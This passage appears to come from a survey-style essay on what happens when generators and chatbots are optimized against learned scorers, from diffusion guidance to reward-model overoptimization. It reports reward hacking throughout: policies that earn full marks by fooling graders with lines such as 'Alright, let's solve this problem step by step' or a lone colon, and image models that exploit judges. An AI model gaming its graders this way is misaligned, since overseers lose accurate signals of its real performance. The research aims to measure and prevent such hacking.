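A critic replied that sampling cannot replace selection when people want something better than the examples. Someone who wants a really good essay has little use for a typical one and needs a reliable way to tell which essay is best. Likewise, people want a function that scores possible futures so that they can choose among them. The critic agreed that engineers could keep the search close to familiar examples, but he thought this would sacrifice quality for typicality. He expected most good futures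 to look strange by today's standards. He also predicted that if engineers trained a generator on every kind of image except faces and steered it with a face classifier, any faces it produced would be nightmarish.

Other participants pointed out that people judge faces almost perfectly but are much worse at judging plans or futures. A face made of goo is obviously wrong and does no harm. But people can label a bad plan as good, and a network trained on their labels then learns the mistake. A failure rate of one in a million is also acceptable for a website, but perhaps not for irreversible decisions.

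StyleGAN's training does optimize against a scorer, because it adjusts the generator's weights to raise the discriminator's score. But the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest images, so the generator can't exploit a weakness for long. One commenter predicted that the faces would become weird if engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator. Hibbard's 2001 plan would have frozen its scorer in the same way.

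### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agreed that some small errors are harmless. Let *U* be the true value of an outcome and *U*′ the learned value, and suppose that the two never differ by more than *ε*. If *s*\* is the truly best outcome and *s*′ is the one with the highest learned value, then

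*U*(*s*′) ≥ *U*′(*s*′) − *ε* ≥ *U*′(*s*\*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*s*\*) − 2*ε*.

However hard the machine searches, it loses at most 2*ε*, but this guarantee requires a small error for every possible outcome. Good results in training show only that the error is usually small for outcomes like the examples. Jenner and Treutlein worried about a learned function that is almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, it might give a high score to an AI that tampers with sensors to make people believe all is well.

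They argued that the generated faces show only that a network can sample from an existing distribution, and nobody has examples of superhuman performance to sample from. The only way they saw to extend Grace's analogy beyond human performance was to optimize against a discriminator, and current discriminators do not withstand that.

This is the best answer to Grace, because searching for the highest score selects for the scorer's largest errors, even rare ones. Suppose one generated face in a million is made of goo, and a scorer mistakenly rates goo above every real face. Someone who looks at 100 faces has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing any goo, but someone who generates 10 million and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly get goo. Milder selection can still help. If the scorer rates most faces accurately, keeping the best of 100 will usually give a better face than taking the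 first.

### Why the most probable picture is not a typical one

One participant suggested that "the faciest possible thing" could instead mean the most probable face. He set all of StyleGAN's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. Soares's supporters objected that they meant a different search. Mathematically, the most probable example also need not be the best or most typical one, even if a generator has learned its distribution perfectly.

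A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If we draw that many numbers from a standard bell curve and treat them as the coordinates of a point, its squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1. The distance is therefore about √3,072, or 55, and rarely differs from this by more than 2. Yet the probability density is highest at the centre, where it is *e*^1,536 (about 10^667) times as high as at a typical sample.

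Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little space there. At half the typical distance from the centre, the density is about 10^500 times higher, but a thin shell has about 10^924 times less volume, so samples land there about 10^424 times less often. If the numbers are the colour values of an image, with zero as medium grey, every sample looks like static, while the most probable image is plain grey. Text is similar, and one of the critics remarked that the most probable essay is a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated over and over.

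In the earlier one-dimensional example with two bell curves, the point of highest density was also the most typical member of the class. In thousands of dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from typical members. The face from the all-zero input does not contradict this, because a generator stretches some regions of its input space and compresses others, so the most probable input need not produce the most probable image.

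A strange-looking maximum does not prove that a network learned its concept badly. In the bell curve example, even a perfect model of static has a plain grey maximum. For the same reason, realistic samples do not show that a search for the maximum would be safe.

### Turning up the guidance

Image generators also allow a compromise between sampling and maximizing. Most use *diffusion*: a network learns to estimate the noise that engineers have added to pictures, then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at each step. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol showed how a classifier can steer these steps towards a class *c*. Each step follows the direction

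∇ₓ log *p*(*x*) + *w* ∇ₓ log *p*(*c* | *x*).

The first term comes from the generator and points towards more plausible pictures. The second comes from the classifier and points towards pictures to which it assigns a higher probability of *c*. The *guidance weight* *w* sets how strongly the classifier influences the sampling. In theory, the process samples pictures with a density proportional to *p*(*x*) · *p*(*c* | *x*)^*w*, but this is only approximate in practice because most steps work on noisy pictures. When *w* is 1, this is the ordinary distribution of pictures of the class, by Bayes' rule. A larger *w* gives more weight to pictures for which *p*(*c* | *x*) is high.

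Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans then removed the need for a separate classifier. The same network estimates the noise once with the user's prompt, giving *ε*_c, and once without it, giving *ε*₀. It then uses

*ε*₀ + *w*(*ε*_c − *ε*₀)

as its estimate, which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, has commonly used a *w* of 7.5.

In the example with bell curves at −1 and +1, gradient ascent on the classifier moved right forever. Guidance with a weight of 10 moves the peak of the right-hand class only from 1 to about 1.6. A weight of 100 moves it to about 2.5 and makes the samples spread about half as widely as before. The generator limits the movement because the classifier's probability cannot exceed 1. Raising that probability from one half to 1 multiplies a picture's density by 2^*w*, or about 1,000 for a weight of 10, which is too little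 to make up for a picture being a trillion times less likely under the generator.

Real image generators show a similar pattern. Moderate guidance makes images match the prompt more clearly but reduces their variety. Very strong guidance tends to produce harsh contrast and oversaturated colours. Grace's defender noticed that stronger guidance in diffusion models that plan a series of actions likewise gave plans that scored higher but were less realistic.

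Guidance supports the sensible-generalization view under moderate optimization pressure, since a scorer that would fail on its own can improve pictures when a generator keeps them plausible. It also supports the critic's point that such a search gives up some quality to stay typical. A generator that assigns almost no probability to an excellent but unfamiliar picture will keep the search away from it, as it does with static.

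### Training a generator to please a judge

Reinforcement learning can push further than guidance because it changes the generator itself. If training penalizes KL divergence from the original generator *p*₀, the ideal result has much the same form as guidance, with a density proportional to *p*₀(*x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*)/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. As *β* shrinks, the original generator has less influence.

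*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treated each removal of noise as a move in a game, with a reward only for the finished picture, and trained Stable Diffusion on several such rewards. One reward came from a beauty scorer, a linear rule applied to CLIP's description of an image and trained on 176,000 human ratings. CLIP can score noise above a photograph, but training on this reward changed the generator's animal pictures from naturalistic images into artistic drawings, not noise. This change fits the ratings, because the highest-rated images in the scorer's training data were mostly artworks.

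Another reward used two learned models. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each picture, and a language model measured how much of the original prompt the description covered. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Before training, the generator never produced a dolphin riding a bike. Training on the whole set of prompts improved even such cases, and the improvement extended to new animals, to everyday objects and to a new activity, taking an exam. This is a clear case of sensible generalization. However, nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the prompts did not ask for that. Black and colleagues suggested that this happened because animals doing such things usually appear in cartoons, or because LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily.

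The same kind of reward failed when the prompts asked for a certain number of animals. In one picture, the generator drew eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas" above them. LLaVA could read, so the generator could earn a high reward by drawing something like the words, even with the wrong number of turtles. Written words are usually good evidence of what a picture shows, because people tend to label things accurately, but here optimization produced a label that didn't match the picture.

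Black and colleagues also rewarded pictures that compress badly, and after enough training the generator produced noise instead of animals. The reward was the exact file size, which involves no learned concept, and the noise was in fact hard to compress. The failure therefore came from leaving the animal out of the reward, which is closer to Yudkowsky's missing boredom than to a misplaced boundary.

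### Newer judges and the flaws they miss

Later experiments used better judges and found similar problems. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on rewards from different judges. HPS predicts which pictures people prefer, GDino detects whether the requested objects are present, and ORM checks whether a picture matches its prompt.

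The HPS reward led to oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and after about 1,200 steps the measurements began to collapse. GDino and ORM led to simple pictures of isolated objects, which scored lower for beauty. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier progress, but the pictures still looked unrealistic. Every reward also led to malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

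To find out why the judges allowed this, Hong and colleagues made 202 pairs of pictures, each pair from the same prompt and with visible flaws in one picture. With ties counted as half correct, eight existing judges scored between 39% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%. HPS scored the better picture higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94. GDino gave tied scores to 143 pairs, and in the rest it scored the better picture higher 46 times and the flawed one higher 13 times. A judge like GDino may not reward malformed limbs, but if they don't lower the score either, a generator can draw them without penalty.

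The researchers then built a judge for this particular fault. They used about 200 generated pictures to refine the instructions for an existing model that asks whether an image contains unrealistic flaws. Their judge scored 80% on the pairs. They added it to each reward and trained the generator again, with these results for realism on an automatic benchmark called WISE:

| Reward used in training | Realism without the new judge | Realism with it |
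|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Even the flawed rewards made pictures more realistic than the original generator's by this measure, so optimizing against them partly worked, unless the benchmark misses the same flaws as the judges. Adding the new judge helped in every case, although the beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55 when HPS was the main reward. The new judge is also a learned scorer, and it still scored the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. A longer search might exploit those mistakes too.

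*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that during training against HPSv2, a version of the same preference judge, picture quality began to collapse around step 160 and the colours became severely oversaturated, even though the score kept rising. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), was partly responsible. It generates several pictures for each prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the standard deviation, so two pictures that score 0.300 and 0.301 produce as strong a training signal as two that score 0.1 and 0.9. When the pictures are almost equally good, this amplifies tiny errors in the judge's scores. Comparing the pictures in pairs instead made training more stable and preserved the generator's original style.

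Other researchers have tried to make the search itself safer. *GARDO* (2025) rewards variety among good pictures and, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), also penalizes pictures on which the judge is uncertain. DDRL, another method in the survey, compares the generator *π* with real data throughout training. It adds a penalty, D_KL(*p*_data ‖ *π*), that becomes large if *π* gives little probability to pictures that are common in the data. This should protect variety, which *DiverseGRPO* (2025) says most training methods neglect.

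Such safeguards can work well over a normal training run. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), a generator trained on one measure of how well pictures match their prompts also improved on another measure not used in training. Its gains came with no greater loss of variety than those of earlier methods. This is good evidence of real improvement and supports the sensible-generalization view at this level of optimization pressure. But we cannot tell from a comparison with earlier methods whether the improvement would continue if the search went on much longer.

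### Recognizable pictures from an ordinary scorer

All these methods relied on a trained generator to keep the pictures plausible. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produced recognizable pictures from CLIP alone, without a generator. Fort also worked on the search of CLIP that produced noise-like images.

The new method still uses gradient ascent to make CLIP's description of the image match its description of a text, but it represents the image differently. Instead of adjusting each pixel separately, it adds up versions of the image at many sizes, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels:

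*I* = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(*P*ᵣ) ).

Here *P*ᵣ is a version with *r* × *r* pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid range of colours. The search adjusts all the versions at once for 100 steps. At each step it shifts the image at random and adds noise, so the score cannot depend on the exact position of a few pixels. The main experiments averaged the gradients of three CLIP models, though one model was enough.

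When Fort and Whitaker optimized the pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. The random shifts, added noise and extra CLIP models gave these patterns some structure but did not make them coherent. Adding the different sizes produced recognizable volcanoes, winter streets and national flags. These pictures also had the balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural photographs.

Coarse pixels offer a partial explanation. One pixel in the 7 × 7 version covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the full image, so its gradient is the sum of 1,024 smaller ones. The sum is 1,024 times as large as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 32 times as large if their directions are random. The search therefore progresses quickly on broad shapes and colours, and more slowly on the fine patterns that fool classifiers. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the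 method works, and some CLIP models produced poor pictures for no obvious reason.

The search also tended to write the words of the description into the picture, a familiar shortcut that works because CLIP gives a high score to pictures containing those words. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a fraction of the picture's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They used similar corrections to discourage overlapping images. People still had to look at the results, recognize what had gone wrong and change the target.

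The result supports the sensible-generalization view because it shows that an ordinary scorer can contain much more than a few cues for telling classes apart. In the argument over Grace's faces, even her defender had assumed that a discriminator does not learn enough to generate good images. But the method does not make CLIP safe to maximize. The 224 × 224 version can still change every pixel separately, so the search could in principle reach any image that direct optimization could, including noise with a very high score. The search reached recognizable pictures instead because it took a different path and stopped after 100 steps, not because CLIP scored any image differently.

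## Reward models: optimizing a learned concept of what people prefer

Developers train chatbots against learned judges much as they train picture generators, but the concept the judge learns is broader. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and people consider accuracy, tone, length and safety together. Reward models are also where researchers have most carefully measured how real quality changes as a search gets stronger.

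### From comparisons to a score

Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Training relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them.

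Developers then freeze the reward model and train the chatbot, which is the policy here, to maximize

average reward − *β* · KL(policy ‖ original policy),

where *β* is again the strength of the penalty. Alternatively, they leave the policy alone and use best of *n*. According to the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a strong search moves the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where a confident tone or tidy formatting can dominate the score. This fits the exploited-boundary view, but it leaves open how far a search can go before quality suffers.

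### A network in place of people

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, instead. For each pair of answers, they recorded a preference for the one the gold model scored higher. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, using the gold model at this stage only to check the results.

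At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and *R* is the gain in the gold score, two formulas fitted the results:

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*)

Here *a* describes the initial improvement and *b* describes how strongly further search undermines it. Each method has its own values of *a* and *b*. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

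The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best of *n*, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak comes at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and has a height of *a*²/(4*b*). The gain has vanished by *d* = *a*/*b*, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*. The peak therefore comes at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1), its height is *b* times that distance, and the gain vanishes about 2.7 times as far out. (The second formula cannot hold very close to *d* = 0, where it gives an infinite slope.)

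Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2 for best of *n*. Quality peaks at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. It would not fall back to its starting level until 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples, so reaching the worst results is impractical. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps without a KL penalty.

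With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and at a greater KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while *b* fell as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

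Gao and colleagues think that ordinary noise in the proxy explains why real quality rises more slowly than the proxy's score, and that answers unlike the training data explain most of the later fall in quality. The early rise supports the sensible-generalization view, because proxies trained on comparisons between ordinary answers could still pick out answers better than the policy usually gave.

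The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is a learned scorer. The results show what happens when one network imitates another, but don't account for any difference between the gold model and what people really want. For instance, human labellers may choose an answer that only looks right. The true peak could therefore come earlier than the measured one.

### Later tests of the curve

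Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, chose the *n* that gave the highest gold score. This peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when they added realistic noise that reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

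The idealized case behind their advice on KL budgets explains why progress is so slow. If the bell curve of quality has a standard deviation of *σ*, a developer has *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, and every answer in the data suits the prompt, the average gain can't exceed

*σ* · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*M*)}).

The first limit holds because a policy that stays close to the original can't put much probability on rare, excellent answers. The second holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the expected best of that many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by less than 40%. The experiments did not clearly distinguish this law from a plain logarithm, which fitted almost as well. Under either, collecting more of the same data soon improves results only a little.

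Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The problem remains because the policy still learns a concept of what people prefer from the same limited examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length changed how quality varied with KL divergence, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

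### Three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has a lot of.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
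| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks good in ordinary use. Across the policy's answers, its scores correlate with true quality at 0.88, and it correctly scores the first answer above the second, which is the most common comparison. Its one serious mistake is scoring the worst answer slightly above the best.

Best of *n* returns the third answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^*n*. It returns the second only if every sample is the second, which has probability 0.49^*n*. Otherwise it returns the first.

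| Samples | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A search over four samples mostly benefits from what the proxy gets right, because the third answer rarely turns up. With 19 samples the improvement is gone, and with 100 the result is much worse than with no search. The expected proxy score rises at every step, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop.

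Optimizing against a proxy can lower true quality from the start, without raising it first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same small set of outputs. One overrates outputs that are rare at first, and as *n* increases, best-of-*n* sampling raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. The other makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and quality falls from the start. The largest error is the same size in both cases, so the change in quality also depends on how soon the search reaches that error.

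*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can stall near a bad answer whose proxy score is above the policy's current average, even if the best answer has a higher proxy score.

### Heavy and light tails

The example has only three answers, but a language model can produce an astronomical number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had shown that the key factor is then how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what this means for the KL penalty.

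The proxy's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is true quality and *X* is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as with a bell curve.

Suppose a policy changes so that the reward model scores one answer in 100,000 a million points too high, which raises the average score by 10. If the chance of an error above *x* under the original policy falls like 1/*x*³, that policy produces such answers about once in 10¹⁸ tries, and the new policy's KL divergence from it is only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance falls like *e*^(−*x*), the divergence is about 10 nats. A KL limit would therefore block the change in the second case but not in the first.

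Under the general theorem, if the error is heavy-tailed, then however tight the KL limit, some policies within it have an arbitrarily high average score but are no better than the original policy. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under the KL penalty improves without limit as developers relax the penalty. The heavy-tailed result doesn't show that training will find the high-scoring but useless policies. Kwa and colleagues think reinforcement learning is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence.

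Whether a proxy's errors are independent of true quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. The same researchers imagine a proxy that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes light-tailed errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. If these errors vary more widely than true quality does, nearly all the very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. Selecting hard on the score then gives answers of only average quality.

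In two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scores were mostly close to a bell curve for both random strings and a chatbot's answers, although one set of random strings was ambiguous. The best string found in a search for unusually high scores beat the average answer by about 1.9 points. However, it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add only 0.02 to the average score. These results suggest light tails, at least as far as the search could reach.

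Quality still fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the errors depended on quality, and the features that earned undeserved points also made the answers worse. That seems plausible, since padding an answer can both raise its score and make it worse. It also means that light tails are not enough to make a scorer safe. Many newer graders return a score between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails, yet searches have still exploited them badly.

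### Process reward models under three kinds of attack

*Process reward models* grade each step of a solution, not just the whole answer. Developers use them to train models on mathematics, where faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct result. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of these models, Skywork and Qwen, under increasing optimization pressure. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, while Qwen looks for the first wrong step, so a solution gets the score of its weakest step.

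The first test involved no search. The researchers reworded correct solutions, and the scores hardly changed, as they should. They then inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. Qwen's scores fell by 0.78 on average, though many corrupted solutions still scored high. Skywork's scores fell by only 0.15.

In the second test, they used gradients to find 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that raised the scores of flawed solutions. They optimized the tokens on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2025. In the third test, they trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

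| | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of new flawed solutions | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Score with the 100 tokens added | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Reward after reinforcement learning | above 0.8 | not tested | 1.0 |
| Correct answers during that training | at most 3–4% | not tested | fell to 0% |

The small Skywork model failed under both the token search and reinforcement learning. Many of the tokens that raised its scores for flawed solutions were connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Qwen resisted the tokens completely but failed within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no wrong step, so it got full marks. The token search could not have found this weakness because it only added text to solutions that already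 contained a mistake. A reward model's resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

To find out what the policy trained against Skywork had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain can't have come mostly from sound reasoning, because so few answers were correct.

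This was a harsh test because the policy, with only 1.5 billion parameters, could solve almost none of the problems, so training had very little correct work to reward. A stronger policy might have earned high scores more easily by solving the problems than by fooling the graders. The results show that these graders do not reliably recognize valid reasoning, but they don't show how often a capable policy would exploit this weakness.

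### Graders fooled by a colon

Developers also use ordinary language models as graders by asking them whether an answer is right. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a 72-billion-parameter grader compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy collapsed into producing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader accepted as correct. Even a single colon could work. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), such strings got false approval up to 80–90% of the time, and the affected graders included GPT-4o and Claude 4.

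These strings are the textual counterpart of fooling images, since nobody would mistake a colon for a solution. An opener usually comes before a real attempt, so it may be a useful cue in ordinary text, as red stitching is for a baseball. But these graders were far more capable than the image classifiers of 2014 and could have explained why a colon doesn't answer a mathematics problem. Being able to explain this doesn't guarantee that a model will use it when assigning the score, as the argument over Hibbard's smile detector had already suggested.

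A weakness in a reward model does no harm until the policy produces an output that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured how often graders accept trivial strings, then used the same graders as the reward in training. If 4% of a policy's answers are strings of one kind, and the grader accepts a tenth of them, one answer in 250 earns an undeserved reward. In that setup, this came to about one per training step, or 300 over the whole run. A policy had exploited a specially engineered grader at roughly that scale. The chance of exploitation therefore depends on how often the policy produces such strings as well as how often the grader accepts them. The rarity of these strings would offer less protection if a policy could reason about its grader and deliberately look for flaws, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down in that case.

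Detailed instructions help graders but do not solve the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a cheap language model a list of criteria for each prompt and trained policies on the share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company, 20 times as expensive to run, graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the cheap grader's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

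The stronger grader may also be wrong, but a constant bias could not make its score rise and then fall. The curve therefore has the same shape as in 2022, with a much better grader and written criteria. Up to the peak, the policy was getting better at answering unfamiliar questions, by a measure not used in its training. The weaker grader's concept of a good answer therefore generalized well for a time, as the sensible-generalization view predicts.

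### Penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard remedy. In the three-answer example, the ideal policy has an expected quality of 0.86 when *β* is about 0.035, slightly better than the best of four samples, and 0.55 when *β* is 0.005. The penalty works well if its strength is right, but we can't tell the right strength from the proxy's scores.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy's score without raising the gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier, which affected quality in much the same way as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the details of their setup. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty could fail even at a very small KL divergence.

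Stopping early is simple and works well when developers can use a better measure of quality to decide when to stop. In the rubric experiment, a developer who stopped at the peak would have kept 31.2% on medical questions instead of an average of 28.2% late in training. Developers can also use the scaling laws to predict where the peak will come. But stopping gives up any further improvement, and it depends on the better measure being accurate on the answers that a strong search finds.

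An overall measure can also miss a particular fault. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on learned visual rewards and checked the results in a simulator. As training went on, the robots succeeded at their tasks more often, but one kind of failure also became more common, so a developer waiting for overall success to fall would not have stopped training.

### Several judges

Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, or penalize answers on which they disagree. In Gans's example, suppose two more reward models agree with the first about the first two answers but give the third answer only 0.3. Its average score falls to 0.41, and the highest-scoring of 100 samples is almost always the first answer, with a quality of 0.9. But if all three models overrate the third answer, averaging doesn't help. They are likely to do so when they learned from the same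 comparisons and none included such an answer.

The published results fit this pattern. A 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that averaging the weights of several reward models reduced overoptimization in earlier tests. It proposes training against every reward that correlates well enough with the true one, instead of a handful of models. This covers a wider range of mistakes, but the set can still include rewards as bad as the one in Gans's example, which had a correlation of 0.88.

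*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related approach to best of *n*. It assumes that the reward model makes errors only on features that don't vary in its training data, so scoring unfamiliar answers pessimistically can avoid those errors. But the search may also reject excellent answers that are unusual.

Yang and colleagues tried a way of adding variety that takes fewer resources. At each training step, they ignored a random subset of the criteria, so a trick that satisfied one criterion was not always rewarded. The table gives the stronger grader's scores for policies with 8 billion parameters.

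| Questions | Peak, all criteria | Late in training, all criteria | Late, about 30% ignored | Late, about 50% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

The change took one line of code and no extra grading, and it slowed the decline in both subjects but did not stop it. On science questions, stopping the original run at its peak would have given a score about 10 points higher than the best of these policies had late in training. The same cheap model still judged every criterion, so leaving some criteria out could not correct a mistake the model made on all of them.

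### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose developers cover a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. Each round adds (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)), so the total is

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*).

Fresh labels therefore add *b* · *d* · log *k* to the gold score. If each round runs to its own peak, the final peak is *k* times as high and occurs at *k* times the distance. This can't hold indefinitely, because the calculation assumes that distances add up and that every new reward model is as reliable near the new policy as the first was near the original. The calculation also leaves *a* unchanged, so fresh labels don't remove the loss due to ordinary noise.

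This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it fits what went wrong in the other cases. If people see the third answer in Gans's example beside the first, they can mark it as worse, and the next reward model can learn from that. The slow progress that Aouad and colleagues found does not contradict the prediction, since all their comparisons came from the original policy. But labels are expensive, and they can correct only the mistakes that people notice.

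Retraining a grader on known tricks takes fewer resources. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* did this with trivial strings, and the retrained graders were harder to fool with them. This may not work against a different kind of trick, just as adding fooling images to a classifier's training set may not.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, used no new human labels. Their reward model also takes the policy's internal activity as input, and a small part of it continues to train after every policy update. On an automatic test of chatbot answers, the policy's win rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than under the same training with a fixed reward model, or 2.9 to 6.1 points higher after correcting for length. On summaries, the gain was 6.3 points. The method needed little extra computation.

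These gains are useful, but the method is limited because the reward model learns from its own scores. For each prompt, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trains the reward model to score the first above the second. Hibbard's later machine would similarly have kept learning from the people it already recognized. In Gans's example, once the third answer appeared among the samples, it would have the highest score, and the update would widen the gap between its score and the lowest one.

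## Go programs: a superhuman player's judgment of which stones are safe

Many of the reward models in these experiments were mediocre judges, and Go programs are a good test of whether a more skilful judge would solve the problem. They evaluate positions far better than people do, can check an evaluation by looking ahead, and learn from the results of games, which the rules decide.

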